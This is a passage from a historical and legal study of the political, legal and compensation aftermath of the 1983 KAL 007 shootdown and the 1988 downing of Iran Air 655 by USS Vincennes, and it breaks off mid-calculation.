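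France, Greece and Turkey did not join the flight bans. The French foreign ministry wanted new safety rules instead. Japan, which had lost 28 citizens, announced its first measures while its prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, told the cabinet that the incident should preferably not affect the main areas of relations with Moscow.

President Reagan had wanted the bans to last until the Soviet Union showed that it would respect aviation safety. His secret order of 5 September, printed in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 102*, provided for consultations on renewing them if it did not. Most governments instead announced bans of fixed length, so Moscow could wait for them to expire. The two-week bans lapsed at the end of September without an apology, a payment or access to the wreck. The Soviet Union meanwhile called the bans illegal and reserved the right to claim damages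 from governments that had broken air agreements with it.

The pilots' boycott began as a private decision, and American officials wanted it to remain one. *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Hill)*, sent to the White House, included a plan to quietly signal support to the pilots' groups. The pilots' international federation had asked for a Soviet guarantee against another attack, but it suspended the boycott after three weeks. *Documents Concerning the Korean Air Lines Incident* (1983) prints its reasons.

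International bodies condemned the shootdown but added no material penalty. On 12 September the Security Council voted on a draft that deplored the destruction of the airliner, recognised a right to compensation and asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Nine states, the minimum for adoption, voted in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland voted against, and China, Guyana, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe abstained, so the draft failed only because of the Soviet veto. The sponsors had added a paragraph on territorial integrity to win over hesitant governments. Guyana still abstained, objecting that the text assumed the result of the investigation it called for. Jordan voted in favour after complaining that the tragedy had become part of the Cold War.

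No state has a veto in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its Council condemned the use of force against the airliner on 16 September 1983 by 26 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions, and its Assembly endorsed the condemnation on 1 October by 65 to 10, with 26 abstentions. The Council's last condemnation, on 6 March 1984, passed by 20 to 2, with 9 abstentions, and called such force a violation of international law. But the Soviet delegation reported home that it had kept American demands for Moscow to accept responsibility and pay compensation out of the text. By then every sanction with a fixed term had expired.

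### What Washington kept

Reagan called the shootdown a crime against humanity, and Congress condemned it by 416 votes to none in the House and 95 to none in the Senate. American news coverage also treated it as a crime, but did not treat the shootdown of Iran Air 655 that way five years later. The US government nevertheless made no changes to the two parts of the US-Soviet relationship that mattered most to Moscow.

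The first was arms control. Talks on medium-range nuclear missiles resumed in Geneva on 6 September, the day after Reagan's television address. Secretary of State George Shultz met Gromyko in Madrid on 8 September, although their angry meeting was mostly about the airliner. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks on 23 November because of the arrival of new American missiles in Western Europe, not because of the airliner.

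Reagan also kept a five-year grain agreement that the two governments had signed on 25 August, a week before the shootdown. It committed the Soviet Union to buying at least nine million tonnes of American grain a year. He had lifted President Carter's grain embargo in 1981 after American farmers complained that they were paying for it, and cancelling the agreement would have cost the same farmers money. Some conservatives accused him of responding to a massacre with only words.

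American officials also had practical reasons for restraint. The State Department warned in its plan that the United States should not be "seen to be ahead in its reaction", because allies might then treat the affair as a quarrel between superpowers and refuse to join. Officials also disagreed over whether to cancel the civil aviation agreement with Moscow outright and whether to penalise foreign airlines that kept dealing with Aeroflot. Some feared that allies would stop cooperating if Washington penalised those airlines.

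### How close it came to a military response

Neither Reagan's directive nor the State Department plan includes the use of force. The directive calls for closer security cooperation in the Pacific with Asian allies, as a signal that need not be tied to the airliner. The United States used the affair to strengthen a policy it already had.

The most dangerous moments came at sea, where American and Japanese ships searched for the wreck off Sakhalin close to Soviet ships doing the same. In October American officials complained that Soviet aircraft and trawlers were obstructing the search, and Soviet officials complained that American aircraft were creating "dangerous situations". The American official who received the Soviet complaint said that the search group had instructions to observe the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. A collision could have killed more people, but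 neither side sent forces to fight.

The indirect effects are harder to measure. Gromyko did not attend the UN General Assembly that September after the governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let his aircraft land at their civilian airports and he declined an American offer of a military airfield. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. A 1990 review for the White House concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger" that autumn, but some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

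The shootdown worsened this atmosphere but did not create it. Andropov had launched a worldwide search for signs of an American first strike in 1981, when he headed the KGB, and the American missiles due in Europe worried Moscow far more than the sanctions on Aeroflot. The tension had also contributed to the shootdown, since fear of intruders had made the Soviet air defences quicker to fire. The quarrel eased considerably after that autumn's General Assembly session. When Shultz met Gromyko in Stockholm on 18 January 1984, he raised the airliner only to discuss safer air routes in the Far East.

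### Who paid

The Soviet Union paid nothing. Nine governments, including those of South Korea, Japan, Canada, Britain and the United States, prepared diplomatic notes on compensation. On 12 September the Soviet embassy in Washington refused to accept the American note and another that the State Department offered on South Korea's behalf. The next day Moscow ordered all its missions to reject such notes and return any that came by post, reasoning that even accepting one might look like accepting the claim. State Department officials thought a case at the International Court of Justice would be symbolic because the Soviet Union had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. They considered asking Moscow to agree to a special referral so that it would have to refuse publicly, but no state brought a case.

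That left Korean Air Lines, which the families sued in American courts under the Warsaw Convention of 1929. The convention makes an airline liable for the death of a passenger on an international flight but caps the amount. For flights to, from or through the United States, a 1966 agreement among airlines had raised the cap to $75,000 per passenger. Families could recover more only by proving wilful misconduct, meaning that the crew knew they were doing something dangerous or wrong, or recklessly ignored the risk.

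Some families first argued that the cap did not apply because Korean Air Lines had printed the warning about it in eight-point type, when the 1966 agreement required ten-point. In *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1989) the US Supreme Court held that the cap applied anyway. That August a federal jury in Washington found that the crew had committed wilful misconduct and awarded $50 million in punitive damages to the families of 137 passengers. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the finding of misconduct, which lifted the cap, but struck out the punitive damages because the Convention allows only compensation.

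Courts then held separate trials to set damages for each death, and the Supreme Court twice limited what relatives could recover. In 1996 it ruled that they could not recover for the loss of the victims' companionship, because the law on deaths at sea covered only financial loss. In 1998, nearly fifteen years after the shootdown, it also ruled out damages for what the passengers had suffered before they died.

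The jury's verdict is hard to reconcile with ICAO's finding that the crew never knew they were off course. The jurors did not have the flight recorders, which were still in Moscow. American judges dismissed claims against the Soviet Union, which had fired the missiles, on the ground of sovereign immunity. They also dismissed claims against the US government. The families therefore had to prove willful misconduct by the crew to get adequate compensation.

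### Article 3 bis

The shootdown changed civil aviation more than it changed Soviet behaviour. ICAO published a manual on interception in 1984 and tightened its interception standards from November 1986, as ICAO later recorded. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific. Reagan also promised civil aircraft free use of GPS once it was ready.

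The most ambitious change was an amendment to the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention required governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they made rules for military ones, but it did not expressly ban shooting at civil aircraft. France had proposed a ban at a conference in Rome in 1973, the year Israel shot down the Libyan airliner, but did not win the required majority. On 12 September 1983 France told the Security Council that it would try again. The ICAO Council then called a special session of the Assembly, which met in Montreal from 24 April 1984 and unanimously adopted the amendment, Article 3 bis, on 10 May.

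In its first paragraph, the states recognise that every state "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in ...". If a state intercepts an aircraft, it must not endanger the people on board. The paragraph does not change states' rights and duties under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence. The second paragraph confirms that a state may order an intruding airliner, or one it reasonably suspects of misuse, to land at a designated airport. The third requires civil aircraft to obey such orders and governments to punish crews that do not. The fourth requires governments to prohibit the deliberate use of their civil aircraft for purposes inconsistent with the Convention.

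By using the verb "recognise", states conceded that the rule already existed, whereas a new promise would have bound them only from the day it took effect. Governments could therefore argue that the Soviet Union had broken the law in 1983, before the article existed. The ICAO Council took that view in its *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993), which treats the article as reaffirming a principle of general international law. The amendment hurt Moscow in this respect, since it rejected Gromyko's claim that a sacred border could justify the attack.

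But Moscow voted for Article 3 bis. Martynov quotes the orders sent to the Soviet delegation at ICAO on 19 September 1983. The delegates were not to oppose a rule against using weapons, provided that it made no reference to the Korean airliner and came with measures against the misuse of civil aircraft and violations of airspace. Moscow argued that without such measures, a ban would in effect license spying by airliner. The second, third and fourth paragraphs of the article meet most of these conditions, and the article names no state.

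The shootdown made the new rule politically possible, and it applied to all states. The rule added no enforcement machinery, and it could not bind any state as a treaty until 102 states had ratified it. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1990. ICAO was still appealing for ratifications in 1993, and the article came into force on 1 October 1998. Australia and the Netherlands later invoked it against Russia over Flight 17. The United States, which had led the campaign against Moscow in 1983, had still not ratified it.

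## Iran Air 655, 1988: a misread display, regret and no punishment

Less than five years after the attack on Flight 007, the United States had to explain why its own navy had destroyed an airliner. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and each attacked ships in the Persian Gulf to damage the other's trade. The US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. That May an Iraqi pilot mistook the frigate USS *Stark* for an Iranian ship and killed 37 American sailors. Washington then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 18 April 1988 the Americans retaliated for an Iranian mine by attacking two oil platforms, and sank or badly damaged three Iranian warships in the fighting that followed.

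The cruiser USS *Vincennes* reached the Gulf a month later. Its crew had never been in combat, and because the Navy had sent the ship at short notice, they had missed two exercises that ships normally completed before a Gulf posting. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a powerful radar to computers and missiles and could track many aircraft at once. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended sending an Aegis ship because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which would give a target only seconds to react.

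### A gunfight in Iranian waters

The fullest account of the morning of 3 July is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), written by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. At about 7:00 Iranian time, the crew of another American ship, the USS *Elmer Montgomery*, saw Iranian Revolutionary Guard gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. The *Vincennes* went north to investigate and sent its helicopter to watch the boats. At 9:45 the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired on them.

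The captain, Will Rogers, asked permission to open fire. Headquarters told him to check that the boats were not leaving, and he replied that they were coming closer. Both American ships started shooting at 10:13.

Critics believe Rogers provoked the fight. Captain Richard McKenna, who commanded the American surface ships and had approved the shooting, later said that the situation had not been out of control and that the *Vincennes* seemed to be looking for action. The pursuit also took the cruiser into Iranian territorial waters. ICAO's investigators placed it there in 1988, but Crowe did not admit this publicly until a television interview in 1992. Iran pointed out in its written case at the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace.

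### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, on a short trip to Dubai. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The cruiser's radar detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as the ship's procedures required for an unidentified aircraft leaving the Iranian coast. The petty officer in charge of identification looked for it in the airline timetable and missed it. The flight was late, and the timetable used Iranian time while the ship kept Bahrain time.

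Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar's signal with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout with 6760 in Mode III, the setting that civil aircraft use. At 10:20 the petty officer reported a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced the error to the petty officer's equipment and the way he used it. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read transponder codes did not follow a selected aircraft, and for almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the distance of the airport. A layer of air over the warm sea was carrying signals unusually far that day, and the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

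The word "F-14" spread through the combat information centre, the darkened room where Rogers was directing the battle. That same minute a forward gun jammed. The cruiser turned hard at 30 knots to bring its rear gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

At 10:21 Rogers told his commander in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would shoot at 20 miles unless the presumed fighter turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial one, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because it was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter.

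In the last minute a petty officer who relayed air-defence information reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He repeated this whenever the internal circuit was free and was shouting by the end. Rogers's air-warfare adviser, sitting beside him, passed on the reports without checking them against his own console. Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. At 10:24 he turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner eight miles away. The dead included 65 children. Of the passengers and crew, 254 were Iranian, and the rest came from the United Arab Emirates, India, Pakistan, Yugoslavia and Italy.

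| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civilian code, from take-off to impact | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Altitude in the last minute | Rising from about 11,000 to 12,950 feet | Falling; 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside its air corridor, just over three miles from the centre line | Leaving the route for an attack position |

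The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew shouted that it was an airliner. Carlson was astonished when Rogers announced that he would fire, but he did not intervene because he thought the crew of Rogers's more advanced ship might know something he did not.

The airliner never answered the American warnings. ICAO's investigators counted eleven, seven of them on a military frequency that the airliner's radios could not receive. The other four were on the civil distress frequency. UPI (1988), citing a summary of the findings, reported that the crew may not have been listening to it, and Fogarty's team thought that the pilots were probably too busy after take-off. Even if they were listening, they might not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. The *Vincennes* addressed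 an "unidentified" aircraft or an Iranian fighter, and gave a ground speed about 50 knots higher than the speed on the pilots' instruments. Only one warning, from the *Sides*, included the airliner's transponder code.

ICAO's investigators also found that the *Vincennes* could not hear the airliner talking to air traffic control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Iran disputed this, arguing that the cruiser had suitable radios. The investigators found no fault with the airliner's pilots, whom ICAO (1989) described as properly certificated and qualified.

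### Why a climbing aircraft seemed to be diving

Fogarty's investigators compared the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from the ship's computers. Because the two differed so much, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are certain of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. Once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he saw or reported a dive. He also thought the officer in charge of his section was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead, and nobody challenged him.

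Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that the petty officer called out the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. Some memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor firmly remembered seeing 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that height only when it was falling into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

General George Crist, head of US Central Command, put more weight on how the ship's officers had organised and done their work. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat next to his own as an adviser, and left the air-defence section to a man who had not finished qualifying for the job. This removed a check on the section's reports. Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the consequence, but he blamed the adviser because the correct altitude was on the adviser's own console.

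Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Navy and its contractor RCA developed Aegis in the 1970s. Scholars of military accidents usually choose between two theories. According to the first, complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail in ways that nobody can predict. According to the second, a well-trained organisation that learns from its mistakes can prevent most failures. Ding objects that both theories start when the equipment is already in service, although designers settle most safety questions before then.

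The Navy bought Aegis by the "waterfall" method, in which engineers write the requirements first and operators try the product only near the end. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships off Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and how fast. He lost the argument after shouting at his boss. Operators in combat therefore had to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy had discussed the software requirements with the engineers in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

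Some evidence for this account predates the shootdown. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, completed its interviews on Aegis testing in March 1988 and published its criticisms three weeks after the disaster. According to Ding, crews in some trials could work out when and from where a mock attack would come. Ding also notes that the Navy's 153-page report never mentions RCA.

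Fogarty's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but their recommendations support Ding more than that conclusion does. They asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screens that the captain used and making the transponder reader follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had proposed.

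Another possible explanation, part design and part bad luck, is that the crew read the wrong aircraft's data. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, and Aegis later changed this to 4131 to match the number from the *Sides*. The old number then passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so a crew member who asked about track 4474 would have got that aircraft's course and height. Ding takes this reconstruction from a Navy captain, Kristen Dotterway, and treats it as possible. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because the recordings showed no moment when two aircraft shared the airliner's number. But his timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. The near match may be a coincidence, but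 it leaves the question less settled than Fogarty's finding suggests.

These explanations cover different mistakes. The design of the transponder reader made the false F-14 report possible. Stress and the lack of a trend display both help to explain the false report of a dive, though nobody can now measure how much each contributed. None of these explains why the cruiser was inside Iranian waters chasing gunboats, which was a matter of command. A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it decided the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and silent. Carlson's crew, on an older ship, read the situation correctly, but they were not under fire.

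Aegis's measurements were right, and it was not designed to recognise types of aircraft, so it did not misidentify the airliner. The crew shot the airliner down because, under pressure, they trusted one another's spoken reports over those measurements. The case therefore differs from one in which an automated system itself chooses the wrong target.

### Regret, self-defence and medals

The *Vincennes* reported at 10:49 that it had shot down an F-14, and the Pentagon repeated this. About twelve hours after the first reports, the Pentagon admitted that the aircraft was an airliner. The Soviet Union had taken six days to admit that its forces had fired on Flight 007. But the American account of how the mistake happened was still wrong. Officials said the airliner had been descending towards the ship, sending a military signal and ignoring warnings. They corrected the first two claims on 19 August,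 when the Pentagon published Fogarty's report.

On the first day, President Reagan called the deaths a terrible tragedy and the shot "a proper defensive action". Two days later he sent Iran a note of deep regret, and when a reporter asked whether this was an apology, he answered yes. His government never made a formal apology or admitted breaking the law. A year later it was still calling the launch a "lawful act of self-defense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*, an opinion article urging the government to accept liability. The United States offered the families money soon after the shootdown but did not settle with Iran until 1996.

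In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Crowe put most of the blame on Iran. He argued that the gunboats had started the fight and that it was "especially reprehensible" to let an airliner fly into it from an airfield the military also used. He called the pilots' failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent". In 1983 Soviet officials had also blamed the dead crew for ignoring signals. But unlike the Soviet government, which hid its evidence for nine years, the Americans published recordings that contradicted their own sailors' accounts.

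Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure that would not go on his record. Crowe objected that the officer was not culpable and that the letter could not stay private after so much publicity, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Crew members received the Combat Action Ribbon for serving in a combat zone. The officer who had coordinated air warfare received a commendation medal for his tour from 1984 to 1988. In 1990 Rogers was awarded the Legion of Merit for his two years in command, in a citation that did not mention Flight 655. None of these awards was for the shootdown, but Iranians had reason to see them as proof that Washington regretted nothing.

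### What other governments did

No government imposed penalties comparable to the flight bans of 1983 on the United States. Iran had few means of doing so, because the two countries had broken off diplomatic relations in 1980 and no American airline flew to Tehran.

Iran asked the Security Council to condemn the attack, which its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, called a massacre that "could not have been a mistake". Vice-President George Bush replied for the United States that the crew had acted appropriately during a battle. The Soviet Union called for American forces to leave the Gulf, but most speakers tended to favour the American position and complained that Iran had not accepted Resolution 598, the Council's 1987 demand for a ceasefire.

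According to *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane*, the Council's president, Paulo Nogueira-Batista of Brazil, proposed a compromise after several days of consultations. On 20 July all fifteen members, including the United States, adopted it as Resolution 616. The Council expressed deep distress at the downing and profound regret for the deaths, welcomed ICAO's investigation and called again for an end to the war. The resolution did not condemn the United States or mention compensation, and Iran could not have obtained more because the United States was likely to veto a stronger text.

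Iran did only slightly better in the ICAO Council, where the United States had no veto. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), a submission to the International Court of Justice, contains the Council's decisions. On 14 July 1988 the Council deplored the use of weapons against a civil aircraft and ordered an investigation. When the investigators reported in December, Iran asked the Council to condemn the shootdown, find that the United States had committed an international crime, call for compensation, and call for an end to threats against civil aircraft in the region and for foreign forces to leave the Gulf. The Council granted none of these requests. In its final resolution, on 17 March 1989, it deplored the "tragic incident", which it attributed to errors of identification, and called the destruction of the airliner accidental.

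Five years earlier, the Council had condemned the Soviet Union for shooting down KAL 007, which its investigators had also found to be a case of mistaken identity. The Council had some grounds for treating the United States differently. The United States had admitted the shot and cooperated with the inquiry, and its warship had been in a real battle. But the United States was also far more popular than Iran, and it is unclear from the record how much this mattered. Iran's delegate, Mahmoud Hajighasemali, complained that the Council's decision was "only paving the way for future occurrences of such acts of violence", the Los Angeles Times reported.

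### Iran's restraint and the ceasefire

Iranian officials threatened revenge in the first days, but Iran is not known to have retaliated militarily. Its losses to American forces in April had left it without the means for a naval war. In March 1989 a bomb destroyed a van that Rogers's wife was driving in San Diego. She escaped, and American investigators never established who planted the bomb.

On 17 July, two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted Resolution 598, and the ceasefire with Iraq began on 20 August. Many people have concluded that the shootdown hastened the end of the war because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join on Iraq's side. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, has stressed that Tehran did not see the event as an accident. Iran's letter accepting the ceasefire cited the 290 deaths as evidence that the war had drawn in other countries.

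That letter gave Iran's public reason for accepting the ceasefire, and the shootdown made the reversal easier to explain. But Iran was already losing the war. Iraqi forces had retaken the Faw peninsula in April and more territory in May and June. In a private letter that became public in 2006, Ayatollah Khomeini justified the decision to other leaders mainly by quoting his Revolutionary Guard commander, who expected no victory for five years and wanted thousands more tanks and guns. The shootdown probably strengthened the case for stopping and may have affected the date, but the evidence does not show that Iran would have fought on without it.

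The claim that Iran took revenge at Lockerbie is weaker. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town, killing 270 people. Investigators first suspected a Palestinian group backed by Syria, and some thought Iran had paid for the attack. The evidence later presented in court pointed to Libya, and in 2001 Scottish judges convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi. A former Iranian intelligence officer has since said that Tehran ordered the bombing, but no court has accepted this. If it were true, an accident that no state punished would have led to a second mass killing, but on the present evidence Flight 655 cannot count as a case of escalation.

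### Two airliners in the American press

In a 1991 article in the *Journal of Communication*, the political scientist Robert Entman compared American coverage of the two shootdowns in *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *CBS Evening News*. In the two weeks after each event, the *New York Times* ran 286 stories on the Korean airliner and 102 on the Iranian one, and the *Washington Post* ran 169 and 82. *Newsweek* put "Murder in the Air" on its cover in 1983 and "Why It Happened" in 1988.

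Entman was more interested in framing, the choice of words, images and facts that leads readers towards one interpretation. Stories about Flight 007 emphasised the Soviet government's guilt and the victims, while stories about Flight 655 treated the shootdown as a technical problem, with much about radar and little about the dead. He also cited opinion polls consistent with his view that the coverage had influenced the public.

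Even an impartial newsroom would have covered the two events differently. Many of the dead in 1983 were American, including a member of Congress, and Moscow was lying about what had happened. In 1988 Washington conceded the main fact within a day. These differences may explain much of the gap in the number of stories, but not why so few of the Iranian victims appeared in the coverage. Polls cannot separate the influence of the reporting from that of the events. Entman's study is good evidence that American journalists judged their own country's mistake more gently, but it does not establish how journalists elsewhere treated either case or whether the coverage changed any government's policy.

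### Is an honest mistake an excuse?

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Nobody aboard Flight 655 was attacking anyone, so the American case depended on mistake of fact, the argument that an honest and reasonable belief in an attack makes it lawful to fire even if the belief is false.

Several governments seemed to agree, and the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who revisited the 1988 debate after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, lists Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil. Their support is weak evidence of a legal rule, because they were speaking in a political debate about a conflict between the United States, a friendly power, and Iran, which had few supporters. A government could also sympathize with a captain under fire without accepting a legal doctrine.

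Sen and Ahmad (2021), in *The Downing of Flight PS752*, set out three possible rules: any honest mistake excuses the state, only an honest and reasonable mistake does, or no mistake does. They conclude that state practice is too inconsistent to have created a custom of excusing mistakes, and favour the third rule, strict responsibility.

They rely partly on the Dogger Bank commission, which found the Russian fire unjustifiable but was not a court. They also cite the International Court of Justice's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment on American attacks in the Gulf, in which the judges treated the necessity of self-defence as a strict and objective test. That judgment does not settle the matter either, because the Americans had hit their intended targets.

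Their practical argument is better. An injured state can rarely prove what a foreign crew believed, because the government that fired holds the evidence. If an honest mistake were a sufficient excuse, that government could excuse itself by keeping its records closed.

Milanovic tentatively suggests that an honest and reasonable mistake might make force lawful in the narrow case where a unit has to react immediately to what looks like an overwhelming attack. This would cover some commanders in Rogers's position, but it would not obviously cover a planned strike or an order from distant headquarters, such as the one that destroyed Flight 007.

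Whether it would cover the *Vincennes* depends on whose reasonableness counts. Rogers acted on what his officers told him, and Fogarty thought him prudent. But the state responsible was the United States, whose own computers showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Washington had held Iraq responsible for the attack on the *Stark*, arguing that the pilot "knew or should have known" that his target was an American ship. Iran quoted this at the International Court of Justice. Under the same test, responsibility in 1988 would depend on what the ship's crew as a whole should have known.

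Human rights law can excuse a person who kills by mistake and still hold the state responsible. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had killed three members of the Irish Republican Army in the mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights excused the soldiers but held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. Sen and Ahmad wrongly cite the case as one in which an honest belief excused the state. By the same reasoning, a court could excuse Rogers's decision and still ask why his ship was in Iranian waters and why it had so little information about airline traffic.

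Two American writers went further. Andreas Lowenfeld argued in 1989 that a state owes compensation whenever its forces destroy an airliner, even without proof of fault. He pointed out that this would not condemn the United States, since responsibility "flows from the action itself". In 1991 David Linnan likewise argued in the *Yale Journal of International Law* that Rogers's mistake, though reasonable, did not make the shot lawful or free the United States from liability.

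Strict responsibility has a drawback that Lowenfeld's formula does not address. If every mistaken shot is an unlawful use of force, the injured state gains a right to countermeasures and a stronger argument for responding with force. A rule requiring payment without a finding of illegality would avoid this, and the United States and Iran eventually did something close to it. Their 1996 settlement ended the case before the International Court of Justice could rule on whether an honest mistake is an excuse.

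## Payment without admitting liability, 1988 to 2003

In July 1988, days after the *Vincennes* destroyed Flight 655, President Reagan promised to pay the victims' families on humanitarian grounds, but his officials denied that the United States owed them anything. Iranian families waited until 1996 for payment, mainly because the two governments disagreed about who should receive the money and what accepting it would mean.

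At a briefing on 11 July 1988, an American official explained how governments set ex gratia sums, according to a transcript at the Reagan Library (1988). When relations are friendly, relatives apply and the paying state considers the circumstances of each case. Otherwise, the state may set a flat amount.

In 1989 the United States offered $250,000 for each Iran Air 655 victim who had worked full time and $100,000 for each of the others, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989). American officials asked the governments of India, Italy, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Yugoslavia to pass the offer on. Iranian families would get the money only if Tehran accepted an "appropriate intermediary", which could be a charity or an insurance company, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press in *Crash compo. offered* (1989).

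### Why Iran refused direct payment

Washington wanted to keep the money away from the Iranian government. The two countries had no diplomatic relations, so the State Department worked through Switzerland. In its written case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the Islamic Republic of Iran (1992) quoted cables from August and September 1988 in which American officials asked the Swiss for a method of payment with "no risk of Government of Iran interference". When a Swiss official asked whether this condition was essential, an American diplomat replied that Reagan had decided it personally. Members of Congress, who had to approve the funds, were at least as firm. The chairman of a House panel wanted a guarantee that the United States would pay nothing unless the money was certain to reach the families.

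In February 1989 Iran named the Iran Insurance Company as the families' representative. The United States asked in April whether the company belonged to the government. It did, and American officials could easily have known this, because American firms had already named it as a state body in claims against Iran. That summer the State Department complained that for a year Iran had ignored its requests for information about the families. Iran had replied, but through the insurance company, which Washington would not accept.

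Iran's objection was partly legal. Under international law, a state has a claim when another state wrongfully kills its citizens, separate from any claim the relatives have. Paying the families directly would have bypassed that claim and left out the cost of the airliner and any promise to prevent a repeat. Foreign Minister Velayati said in July 1988 that Iran would accept compensation only if the United States admitted responsibility.

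Iran also complained of unequal treatment. The United States had paid the Japanese government directly after an American nuclear test in the Pacific injured the crew of a fishing boat. In July 1989 a State Department spokesman confirmed that the other governments with citizens on Flight 655 would receive their money directly and that only Iran had to find an intermediary.

### Three treaties at the International Court of Justice

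Iran sued the United States at the ICJ on 17 May 1989, two months before it received a specific offer. It had to rely on treaties because the United States no longer accepted the court's general jurisdiction. Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989) cited two treaties, and Iran added a third in 1990.

| Treaty | Iran's argument | American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | The ICAO Council was wrong to reject Iran's requests in March 1989, and Iran could appeal | The Council had discussed policy and technical matters, not decided a legal dispute, so there was nothing to appeal |
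| Montreal Convention, 1971, on crimes against civil aviation | The United States had a duty to punish those responsible | The treaty covers individuals such as terrorists, not armed forces, and Iran had not tried negotiation or arbitration first |
| Treaty of Amity, 1955, between Iran and the United States | The attack violated freedom of commerce and navigation | The treaty had no real connection with the shootdown, and Iran had not tried to negotiate |

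The Treaty of Amity was probably Iran's best legal ground. The United States had relied on it at the same court after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran argued that the United States, now the defendant, could not reject a treaty it had used as a claimant.

In its *Memorial* (1990), Iran asked the judges to declare that the United States had broken international law, order it to stop endangering aircraft in the Gulf, and award compensation. Papp notes that Iran also wanted punitive damages. In March 1991 the United States objected that the court lacked jurisdiction, a question the judges had to settle before they could consider who was at fault.

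Iranian and American lawyers met six times in late 1989, but the talks failed because the Americans still refused to accept legal responsibility. The International Court of Justice set a hearing on jurisdiction for 12 September 1994. Five weeks before the hearing, both sides asked for a postponement because they were negotiating, according to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

### The settlement of February 1996

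The United States and Iran signed a settlement on 9 February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the "heirs and legatees" of 248 Iranian victims, according to the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The other $70 million settled Iranian banking claims at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries had set up in The Hague in 1981 to deal with disputes from the Iranian revolution.

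President Clinton gave the individual rates in a report to Congress, published by the White House (1996). Families would receive $300,000 for a victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for one who had not. These rates and the total of $61.8 million give the number of victims in each group. If *w* is the number of wage earners, then

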